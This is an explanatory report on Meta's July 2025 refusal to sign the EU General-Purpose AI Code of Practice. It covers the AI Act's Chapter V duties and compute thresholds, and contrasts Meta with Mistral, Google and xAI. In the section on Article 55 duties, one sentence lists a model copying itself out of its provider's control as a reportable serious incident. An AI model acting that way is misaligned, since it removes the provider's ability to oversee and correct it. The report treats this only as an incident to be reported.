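# Meta's refusal to sign the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

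## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models, and what the Code is

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary companion to that chapter. Companies can sign the Code and follow its commitments to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025. Eight days later Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Llama models, announced that it would not sign.

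A company that declines to sign the Code still has to obey the Act, so the Act comes first here.

### Which models the Act covers

The duties in Chapter V fall on a model's provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether it charges for the model or gives it away. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which carry the same date as Meta's announcement, a company places a model on the market when it first uploads the model to a public repository for download, or builds it into a chatbot or a mobile app. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

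Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. This definition has no numerical test, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even if its training took ten times the threshold, while an unusually versatile model qualifies even below it.

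Providers of a smaller class of models, those with systemic risk, have extra duties. These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and could therefore cause large-scale harm to public health, public security or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the Act dated 30 July 2026.

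A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the notification may fall due before training has finished. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider must prove this, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them to be safe still presents the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

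Anyone can do the arithmetic for a model whose size and training data are public. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the parameters should change. That gives

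6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or nearly four times the threshold. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent in such estimates, and a figure 30 per cent lower would still come to about 2.7 × 10²⁵. The sum also leaves out later fine-tuning and any synthetic training data that the company generated for itself, both of which count towards the total. So the presumption plainly covers Llama 3.1 405B.

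*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) reported that about 33 models would cross the 10²⁵ threshold, while the drafters of the Code expected the strictest rules to reach only 5 to 15 providers at a time. The two numbers are closer than they look, since one provider can have several models over the threshold. Even Prović, who works at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, calls the threshold "a crude proxy". The Commission can change it without a new law.

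### The duties

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models at large, and Article 55 adds to them for models with systemic risk.

| Article | What the provider must do | Which providers |
|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request | All, except for free and open-source models without systemic risk |
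| 53(1)(b) | Give developers who build on the model the information they need about its capabilities and limits | Same |
| 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All |
| 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the content used for training, on the AI Office's template | All |
| 54 | Appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market | Those based outside the EU, with the same exception as 53(1)(a) |
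| 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Systemic risk only |
| 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Systemic risk only |
| 55(1)(c) | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | Systemic risk only |
| 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | Systemic risk only |

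Some of these requirements are broader than they sound. EU law lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining, and a provider's copyright policy must include using state-of-the-art technology to find and respect those opt-outs. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of fundamental-rights law. The European Commission also counts serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying itself out of the provider's control. The risk work under Article 55 starts with the main training run and continues for as long as the model is in use. Any further development by the same provider counts as part of the same model.

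Companies that adapt another company's model rarely take over these duties, so in practice they stay with Meta. As a guide, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which alone exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

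### The exemption for free and open-source models

Meta has released Llama models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters. The Act's open-source exemption appears to fit such releases, but it removes only three duties: preparing technical documentation, providing information to downstream developers, and appointing an EU representative. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, according to the European Commission, publishing a model's parameters does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

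To qualify, a provider must publish the parameters together with information on the model's architecture and use, and must do so under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of those four rights is missing, the exemption is gone. The Commission's examples of terms that disqualify a licence are:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
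- a requirement to obtain a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of monthly users;
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence may require credit for the original developer and place proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. The provider may not make money from access to the model. In the Commission's reading, a provider breaks this condition if it hosts the model only on its own website and shows advertisements to users there. The provider may sell optional services alongside a freely available model.

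A model with systemic risk loses the open-source exemption entirely, whatever its licence. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is enough to disqualify it. Whether a smaller open-weight model qualifies depends on the terms of its licence.

### Who wrote the Code, and what is in it

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and much in them depends on words such as "adequate" and "state of the art". For most products, the EU fills such gaps with technical standards from European standards bodies. As Prović explains, that process can take years, and the duties on general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice to be used until standards exist.

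According to the European Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, smaller companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The AI Office ran the process, which took eleven months and four rounds of drafting. The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it appeared "more than two months after the original deadline", according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. Companies then had 23 days to study it before the duties began on 2 August. If no code had been ready by then, or if it had been inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules on every provider.

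Separate groups of authors wrote the Code's three chapters. The European Commission offers the first two to all providers and the third only to the few whose models carry systemic risk, according to its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The **Transparency** chapter turns the documentation duties into a standard form, with entries for the model's architecture, training data, intended uses, and computing and energy consumption. A signatory keeps the completed form for at least ten years, gives it to the AI Office on request, and normally answers requests from downstream developers within 14 days.

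**Copyright.** Signatories commit to adopting a written copyright policy, collecting only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web, and respecting machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that states which parts of a website crawlers may visit. They also commit to taking steps against outputs that infringe copyright and giving rightsholders a way to complain.

The **Safety and Security** chapter has by far the most commitments. A signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk, tests each model against it, decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on the model. Most of the other commitments cover security, who inside the company is responsible for risk, and incident reporting.

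The Code contains twelve commitments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the first two chapters have one each, which leaves ten for Safety and Security. The Code has no separate chapter for the training-content summary, which a company must publish using the AI Office's template whether or not it has signed.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 56 the AI Office "may invite" providers to adhere to a code, and under Articles 53 and 55 providers "may rely" on one to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must satisfy the Commission that it complies through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". Only a standard brings a legal presumption that the provider complies with the duties it covers, so following the Code gives a company less legal protection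 than following a future standard would.

The Code could serve this purpose only after an official assessment. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports the Commission's opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Meta had refused to sign two weeks earlier, when nobody outside the Commission could be certain that a signature would help show compliance.

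### The timetable, and what changed in 2026

The rules take effect in stages, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the first year, a company could therefore break the law without the Commission being able to act on it.

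Llama 3.1 405B is in the older group, so Meta has until August 2027 to make it comply. The European Commission does not expect providers of such models to retrain them or make them unlearn anything if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must still disclose and justify the gaps in their copyright policy and training-content summary.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments left the rules for general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55) and all three of their dates unchanged. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, reaches the same conclusion.

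The Omnibus slightly changed the Code's standing. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". It was never very clear what that would have meant for a company that had not signed. The European Union has now deleted the power, and its stated reason was that codes have "limited legal effect" and need no such approval. The same amendment makes the Commission responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, with the AI Board advising. The two had previously shared that responsibility.

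The AI Office's authority over products has grown too. It already supervised AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. With some exceptions, it now also has sole charge of systems from another company in the same corporate group, and of AI systems inside the very large online platforms that the EU regulates under separate rules. A company like Meta, which develops models and runs social networks, therefore has one supervisor for its models and much of what it builds on them.

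## Meta's reasons for refusing

Meta first threatened to stay out of the Code in February 2025, more than five months before it refused to sign. In February it called the draft unworkable and bad for open-source models. In July it instead cited legal uncertainty, overreach and harm to European business. It gave almost no detail either time. Meta gave its fullest account of its objections in October 2025, but most of it concerns the AI Act rather than the Code.

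### The threat in February

On 4 February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's incoming head of global affairs, spoke by video link at a Meta event in Brussels. He called the draft Code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", according to Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*. Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, quotes him as saying that the rules "go beyond the AI Act in ways that are, frankly, unworkable". Kaplan added that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood, which left room for the company to change its mind because a third draft was coming.

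Calling a requirement infeasible means claiming that a developer cannot meet it at all. The natural way to support that claim is to name the requirement, but Kaplan named none in any of these reports. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* gives a slightly longer version of the phrase, "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements", also without an example. Meta's own notice of the interview, *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025), is three sentences long and does not mention the Code.

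Others in the industry raised similar objections. Stieffatre notes that eight technology lobby groups had told the Commission in January that the Code would add requirements from outside the Act. Google's Kent Walker called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", though Google later signed it.

That spring, Ania Helseth, a policy manager in Meta's Brussels office, made a more concrete complaint on *HL Influencers*, a podcast by the law firm Hogan Lovells. She would not take a position on an unfinished Code, but she objected to how the EU was writing it. She said that a great many parties were helping to draft it but only AI companies would have to comply, and that developers had to plan their next models without knowing the rules. If a developer then held a model back from Europe, she argued, local firms that wanted to adapt it would lose out too. Helseth wanted the EU to pause the law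 and rethink it.

Figures from the industry group CCIA give some support to the first part of this. The group told Politico that model providers made up only 5 per cent of the roughly 1,000 interested parties (Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). However, a head count is a poor measure of influence, and two non-profit organisations complained at the time that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages" in the process.

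### Support from Washington

Kaplan also said in February that the Trump administration was prepared to defend American technology companies. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli quoted him in Bloomberg's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*: "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience." At a summit in Paris a week after the Brussels event, Vice-President JD Vance urged Europe not to "strangle" the AI industry.

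In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form. A person familiar with the letter told Volpicelli and colleagues that it described the Code as excessively burdensome and also criticised the AI Act as a whole. Haeck, whose newspaper obtained the letter, quotes its main objection: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act."

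That is very close to what Kaplan had said in February, and Meta's complaints had probably reached Washington, since he had promised to deliver them. But Google and the lobby groups were making the same point, so the resemblance does not show that the letter was Meta's work. The letter also concerned the third draft, which the experts later revised.

American criticism continued after the Code was finished. On 1 August, the day the Commission published its first list of signatories, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Meta had been free to refuse and had already done so. The charge makes more sense as a complaint about pressure, because the Commission had warned that companies outside the Code could expect closer supervision.

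### The statement of 18 July

Kaplan announced the refusal in a LinkedIn post of about 130 words. TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reproduces the post. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and then made three claims.

Meta's first reason was that the Code creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". Kaplan did not list them. He could have meant that some commitments are vague, that they clash with other laws, or that nobody knew how much protection a signature would give. The last of these was a fair point on 18 July because, as Kroet noted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, the member states had yet to approve the Code. That doubt lasted two weeks. A later section covers whether signing has brought certainty since then.

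Kaplan's second claim was that the Code contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". This is the easiest of the three to check, since readers can compare each measure in the Code with the articles of the Act. The post gives no example of such a measure, though this claim needed one most.

The third reason was that this "over-reach" would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them. Kaplan offered no estimate, gave no example of a company in difficulty, and did not explain how a voluntary document would cause this harm. A provider can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and keep releasing models. Helseth does describe how the harm could occur, with developers withholding models and downstream companies going without them, but that explanation depends on duties that developers cannot avoid.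 It is therefore an argument about the Act rather than the Code, unless officials also hold non-signatories to the Code's measures.

Kaplan did not repeat the technical complaint from February. He neither called the final Code unworkable nor mentioned open-source models. The experts may have addressed some of Meta's concerns in the later drafts, or Kaplan may just have kept the post short.

### The companies' letter

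Kaplan cited in support a letter in which dozens of European companies had asked the Commission to "stop the clock". The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter at the start of July 2025. The signatories include large firms such as Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, along with many start-ups and a few trade associations. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and proposed delaying the AI Act's main duties by two years, for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

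The letter is good evidence that Meta was not alone in finding the EU's rules too heavy, but it is weak evidence about the Code. Its signatories wrote before the final text came out, and their only complaint about the Code was that the Commission had not yet released it. They did not argue that it went beyond the Act. Kaplan blurs this difference in his post by switching from "this Code" to "this regulation" in the next sentence and then citing the letter, which was about the regulation. A company could evidently want the law delayed and still sign the Code. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, signed the letter, and Mistral signed the Code within weeks.

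Kaplan also got some of the names wrong. TheFly's version of his post attributes the letter to 44 businesses "including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP". Airbus and BNP Paribas signed, but Bosch, SAP and Siemens are on neither the coalition's own list nor the one in RCR Wireless' early July article, *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. Both lists include Siemens Energy, a separate company. Kaplan or Meta probably corrected the post, since the version in ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* refers only to "over 40 of Europe's largest businesses" and gives no names.

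The mistake seems to have come from a joint newspaper interview of 13 July 2025, five days before Kaplan's post, in which the chief executives of Siemens and SAP criticised European rules on data. Meta (2026) quoted the interview in a document it sent to the Commission the following March. So two of the three companies had complained about EU regulation, but they had done so elsewhere.

### The Commission's reply

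Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had already told reporters on 4 July that companies would get neither a pause nor a grace period, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. After Meta's announcement, he told Bloomberg that providers outside the Code "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", as Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* reported. A spokesperson gave Politico a similar answer and called the Code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

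These replies describe the consequences of refusing but do not address the charge that the Code exceeds the Act, and the word "benchmark" gives Meta's worry some support. If officials judge every provider against the Code, any measure in it that goes beyond the law will burden companies that never agreed to it. In the spring, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, had told Haeck that the challenge was to make the obligations behind the Code "somehow applicable to those that don't sign". Benifei does not speak for the AI Office, but a company's lawyers would have noticed the remark. Fines for model developers can reach 3 per cent of annual sales.

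### Meta's longer account

Meta (2025) set out its objections on 14 October in response to the Commission's call for evidence ahead of the Digital Omnibus. It asked the EU to pause the AI Act and delete all of Chapter V. The submission is the most detailed case Meta has made, but its pages on AI mention the Code only in passing.

Meta argues first that computing power is a bad measure of risk. It says companies cannot count training operations precisely because they train on mixed hardware and have no common method. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and Stanford's S1 came close to the leading systems on reasoning at a fraction of the cost, while a very large model that only translates would do little harm. These arguments have some merit, but the uncertainty in the count matters only near the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B is well above it.

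A second group of objections concerns vague duties in the Act. The Act requires evaluation by "standardised protocols", but Meta says researchers have not agreed on any. It also requires providers to keep their documentation up to date without specifying how large a change calls for a revision, and to have "adequate" cybersecurity without setting a technical baseline. Meta estimates that meeting these duties would take millions of euros and tens of full-time technical staff for each model release, but does not show how it reached those figures. These complaints describe legal uncertainty, and they may be what Kaplan had in mind in July. But the uncertainty is in the Act, and the Code is meant to fill such gaps. A company troubled by the missing detail therefore seems to have a reason to want a code, even if it dislikes this one.

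Meta's most specific complaint about overreach concerns the template for the training-content summary. The Act asks for a "sufficiently detailed summary", and Meta says the AI Office's template goes further than legislators intended and forces companies to reveal commercially sensitive information. Whether or not that is right, the template is separate from the Code and applies to every provider.

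Meta's last objection is to Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, under which providers should follow EU copyright rules wherever they trained their models. Meta argues that copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where a model is trained should govern the training, and a company that complied with that law should not have to meet European standards as well. This objection, too, is to the Act rather than the Code, since the Act requires every provider to have a copyright policy.

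Meta's submission of 11 March 2026, the source of the Siemens and SAP quotations, responded to a broader Commission review of digital law. In it, Meta cites the "stop the clock" letter again, this time with names that are on the list, and says that the Omnibus proposals "fall far short" of what industry wanted. Meta also gives examples, which the July statement lacked. It says that regulatory uncertainty delayed its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months, that the assistant arrived in March 2025 with only text features, and that the AI functions of its Ray-Ban glasses came a year late. It also cites a survey by ACT, an app developers' association, in which European AI developers were 34 per cent more likely than American ones to report regulatory delays.

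These examples make it believable that EU rules slow products down, but they are little evidence about the effects of the Code itself. The assistant reached Europe four months before the Code's final text existed, and Meta blames the regulatory environment as a whole.

*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned paper listed next to this submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for the general-purpose rules to be paused until at least August 2028. Its place in the register suggests that it came from Meta, but nothing in the paper confirms this. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it granted neither the pause nor the deletion of Chapter V.

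### A stronger case for refusing

Nothing so far explains why Meta in particular refused a document that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. One can build a better case from how Meta differs from them, but this is a reconstruction, since Kaplan did not make that argument in either statement.

The AI Act legally requires results, such as an "adequate" level of security, and lets a provider argue that its own methods achieve them. A company that signs the Code also promises to take particular measures. If it misses one, a critic can point to the broken promise without first showing that the Act required the measure. A company that expects trouble keeping some of the promises therefore has more room to defend itself if it doesn't sign.

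Meta might expect trouble complying with the Code because its models are open-weight. OpenAI runs its main models on servers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, change a model or switch it off. Meta can do none of this to copies of Llama that people have downloaded, and protecting a model's parameters from theft is pointless once they are public. This makes it harder for Meta to keep commitments to manage risk and track incidents throughout a model's life. The Act already imposes both duties on models with systemic risk, so signing adds risk only to the extent that the Code's requirements are more detailed than the Act's.

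Meta also trains its models on public posts by its users. When it announced this plan in 2024, the privacy group NOYB and the Irish data protection authority objected, and the question went to the European Data Protection Board. According to Meta, the board eventually approved the legal mechanism the company had originally proposed, but the process caused a year's delay. Signing the Code would not have prevented a similar dispute, because the Code helps companies show compliance with the AI Act and does not settle data protection questions. This makes signing less useful to Meta but hardly explains why the company would see it as a risk.

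The copyright commitments look like the most dangerous ones for Meta to sign. Authors in the United States have sued the company for training Llama on their books without permission. Signatories of the Copyright chapter promise to collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, which Engadget sums up as a ban on training with pirated works. Lawyers for authors could quote that promise in court as a standard that Meta had failed to meet in the past or was still failing to meet. The Act requires Meta to have a copyright policy but lets the company choose the wording.

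Even this version does not explain the whole refusal. Meta rejected the Code after the Commission had made clear that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI* (2025) observed. xAI soon used that option. If copyright and open weights had been the only problems, Meta could have signed the Transparency chapter, which mostly standardizes how companies provide what the Act already requires. Refusing all three chapters looks more like opposition to the whole regime. This fits with the October submission, since signing up to a scheme for complying with Chapter V would weaken Meta's case for deleting it.

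Some commentators suspect a commercial motive. City AM's *Meta* suggests that the refusal could be part of a wider effort to shape AI governance on the company's own terms, at a time when Meta was starting to make money from Llama and becoming less open. Critics in the article accuse Meta of "open source washing", because Llama's licence let people use the model but not compete with it. Helseth had told Hogan Lovells that developers could use Meta's models "without license". No source shows what Meta's executives considered, so the motive is a guess. Still, the shift away from openness weakens Meta's argument about the special difficulties of releasing weights, which don't apply to models it keeps closed.

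## Why Mistral and Google signed, and why xAI signed one chapter

Mistral wanted the AI Act postponed, Google criticized the draft Code within a week of Meta doing so, and xAI objected to parts of the final text. All three still signed at least one chapter before the Act's duties began on 2 August 2025.

### Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company that has released many of its language models as open weights, was the first leading developer to commit to the Code. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed OpenAI as the second, on 11 July, one day after the Commission published the final text. The Commission had not yet finished assessing the Code.

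Eight days earlier, MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) had reported that Mistral wanted the Act paused for two years. Signing the Code was consistent with that position. The letter from the EU AI Champions Initiative, which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed, objected only to the Code's absence, and by 11 July the Code was out. The Commission had also rejected the delay, as ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reported, so Mistral would have to comply with the Act whether or not it signed the Code. A company that wanted more time may well find the Code the easier way to comply.

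Mistral's reasons for signing are harder to document than Google's or xAI's, so any account of them is partly inference. The most plausible reason is commercial. On a Mistral AI web page about Europe's future in AI, Mensch warns that the continent's citizens, businesses and governments are "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance" in technology. A company that presents itself as the European alternative and hopes to sell to governments would have to explain why it stayed out of the EU's own code. Mistral also can't hold a product back from Europe as easily as Meta, which would still have most of its market, because Europe is Mistral's home.

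Size probably mattered too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), written before the first signatures, warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models. Meta has the lawyers to deal with those requests, while a young company has fewer people to spare and more to gain from a ready-made form. But a small company also has fewer people to carry out what it has promised, which weakens the argument. Mistral even signed the long Safety and Security chapter, though the Commission had made it optional for providers that neither have a model with systemic risk nor plan to develop one.

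Like Meta, Mistral releases open-weight models that it cannot recall or monitor once they are published, yet it signed all three chapters. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models that also publishes weights, did the same. Of the 58 names on the "stop the clock" letter, only these two later signed the Code.

A company that releases open weights can therefore still sign, although open weights may make signing more burdensome for Meta than for the other two. The heaviest commitments apply only to models above the systemic-risk threshold, which Llama 3.1 405B exceeds. How much Mistral took on depends on which of its models exceed it.

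Mensch kept objecting after Mistral signed. The Stack, a technology news site, later reported that he and six other chief executives, including those of SAP and ASML, had met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and published an article calling for more lenient AI rules. They complained that Europe was "still debating regulation" more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Meta could likewise have signed and continued lobbying against the rules.

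### Google

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told Haeck (2025) on 10 February 2025 that the draft code was a "step in the wrong direction", six days after Kaplan attacked it. Haeck thought that criticism from Google and Meta together had endangered the whole plan. That was reasonable in February, because a voluntary code without them would have left out two of the world's largest AI developers.

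Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. Walker's post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, is more specific than Kaplan's. He wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the initial text did. He also wrote that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could "chill" the development and deployment of models in Europe.

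The copyright reservation is oddly worded, because a voluntary code can't change copyright law. Walker presumably meant that signatories promise more than the law requires, and The Decoder read the post that way, but he named no such commitment.

His worry about approvals is less clear. The Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without waiting for the AI Office to approve it. The risk assessment and report required by the Safety and Security chapter take time, and Walker wrote in the same post that "prompt and widespread deployment is important". If he feared that the AI Office would come to treat these reports as applications for permission, his complaint was about how officials might apply the Code, and he did express his hopes for the Code "as applied".

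The objection about trade secrets has more obvious substance, because the Transparency chapter's form covers details that competitors would like to see. The Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, but some of the information also goes to companies that build on the model. Since the Act itself requires documentation for both groups, refusing to sign would have freed Google only from the Code's version of the duty.

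Most of Google's objections have a counterpart in Meta's, though Meta set out several of its own only months after refusing.

| Subject | Google, 30 July 2025 | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on AI in Europe | The Act and the Code "risk slowing" development and deployment | The Code will "throttle" both (July 2025) |
| Going beyond the law | Only on copyright | Measures "far beyond the scope" of the Act, none of them named (July 2025) |
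| Copyright | Departures from EU copyright law | The Act should not apply EU rules to training done elsewhere (October 2025) |
| Trade secrets | Some requirements could expose them | The template for the training-content summary exposes sensitive information (October 2025) |
| Delay | Steps that slow approvals | EU regulation held back its AI assistant and smart glasses (March 2026) |
| Legal uncertainty | Not mentioned | A main reason for refusing (July 2025) |
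| Final text against the drafts | Better | No comment |

The two companies differ most in how certain they sound, with Walker writing that the Code "could" do harm and Kaplan writing that it will. On copyright, Google accepted EU law as the standard and objected to departures from it, while Meta objected to the reach of the law itself. The last two rows may explain more of Google's decision to sign than the others do. Google did not complain of legal uncertainty, and it thought the drafting process had improved the text, so it had some reason to expect further benefits from taking part.

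Walker's post supports that reading. He promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate" and to be an "active voice" for policies that favour innovation. Signatories get some chance to do this. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, show signatories any new text and invite them to sign it. In August 2026, the Commission's page about the Code also noted that signatories had set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Companies that haven't signed can still lobby, but they aren't part of the taskforce.

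Walker also supported his case with an estimate that AI could add 8 per cent, or €1.4 trillion, a year to Europe's economy by 2034. The estimate covers AI in general, and he gave no figure for how much of that gain the Code would put at risk, so we can't judge from it whether signing was wise.

By the time Google decided, few other companies would have been on its side if it had refused. Walker opened by saying that Google would "join several other companies, including U.S. model providers". OpenAI had committed on 11 July and, in The Decoder's summary, called the Code a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in the region. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported on 22 July that Anthropic would sign too, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had reportedly said the same of his company. Microsoft was on the Commission's first list of signatories.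 Of these American companies, only Google published a widely noticed list of reservations with its announcement.

Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported at the end of July 2026 that OpenAI had publicly described how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code's commitments. The timing suited OpenAI because the Commission was about to gain the power to enforce the rules.

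### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter and nothing else. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its statement. The company said that it "supports AI safety" and that one portion of the Act and the Code promotes it. The other parts, in its view, contained requirements that were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were clearly an "over-reach". Kaplan had used the same word thirteen days before.

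Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* described both companies as having "strong reservations". Google still signed the full code, while xAI's reservations led it to sign only one chapter.

The chapter xAI signed contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments and is the most demanding of the three. Because xAI turned down the two less demanding chapters, its choice is hard to explain as an attempt to do as little as possible. It looks more like a disagreement about what AI regulation is for, and it fits with Musk's long record of warning about the dangers of advanced AI. A less flattering explanation is that xAI did not want rightsholders to quote the copyright commitments against it, a risk Meta also faced.

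xAI did not say which copyright provisions it considered excessive. Nor did it give a separate reason for rejecting the Transparency chapter. Its complaint was also about "the AI Act and the Code" together, and a company cannot opt out of the Act.

When the European Commission published its list of signatories, it wrote that because xAI signed only the safety chapter, it would have to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations "via alternative adequate means". Under a general rule in the Commission's FAQ, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code "in that respect" but keeps it for the rest.

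On systemic risk, the AI Office therefore concentrates on whether xAI follows the chapter it signed. On documentation and copyright, xAI has to explain its own measures and why they satisfy the Act, as Meta must in all three areas. xAI may gain less from this arrangement than it hoped, because its safety reports already give the AI Office a good deal of information about its models, even without the standard documentation form.

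xAI's position on the Code does not appear to have changed since Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took it over in February 2026. In September 2026 the European Commission still listed it as "xAI", with the same sentence about alternative adequate means, although the business now calls itself SpaceXAI.

However, SpaceXAI is willing to change a product to comply with the Act. It said it would add an invisible, detectable watermark to text that Grok generates from 7 November 2026, and gave the AI Act as the reason, according to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). The watermark is meant to meet the Act's rules on marking AI-generated content, which are separate from the model documentation covered by the Transparency chapter. It doesn't show how the company documents Grok or what its copyright policy contains.

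### The list of signatories

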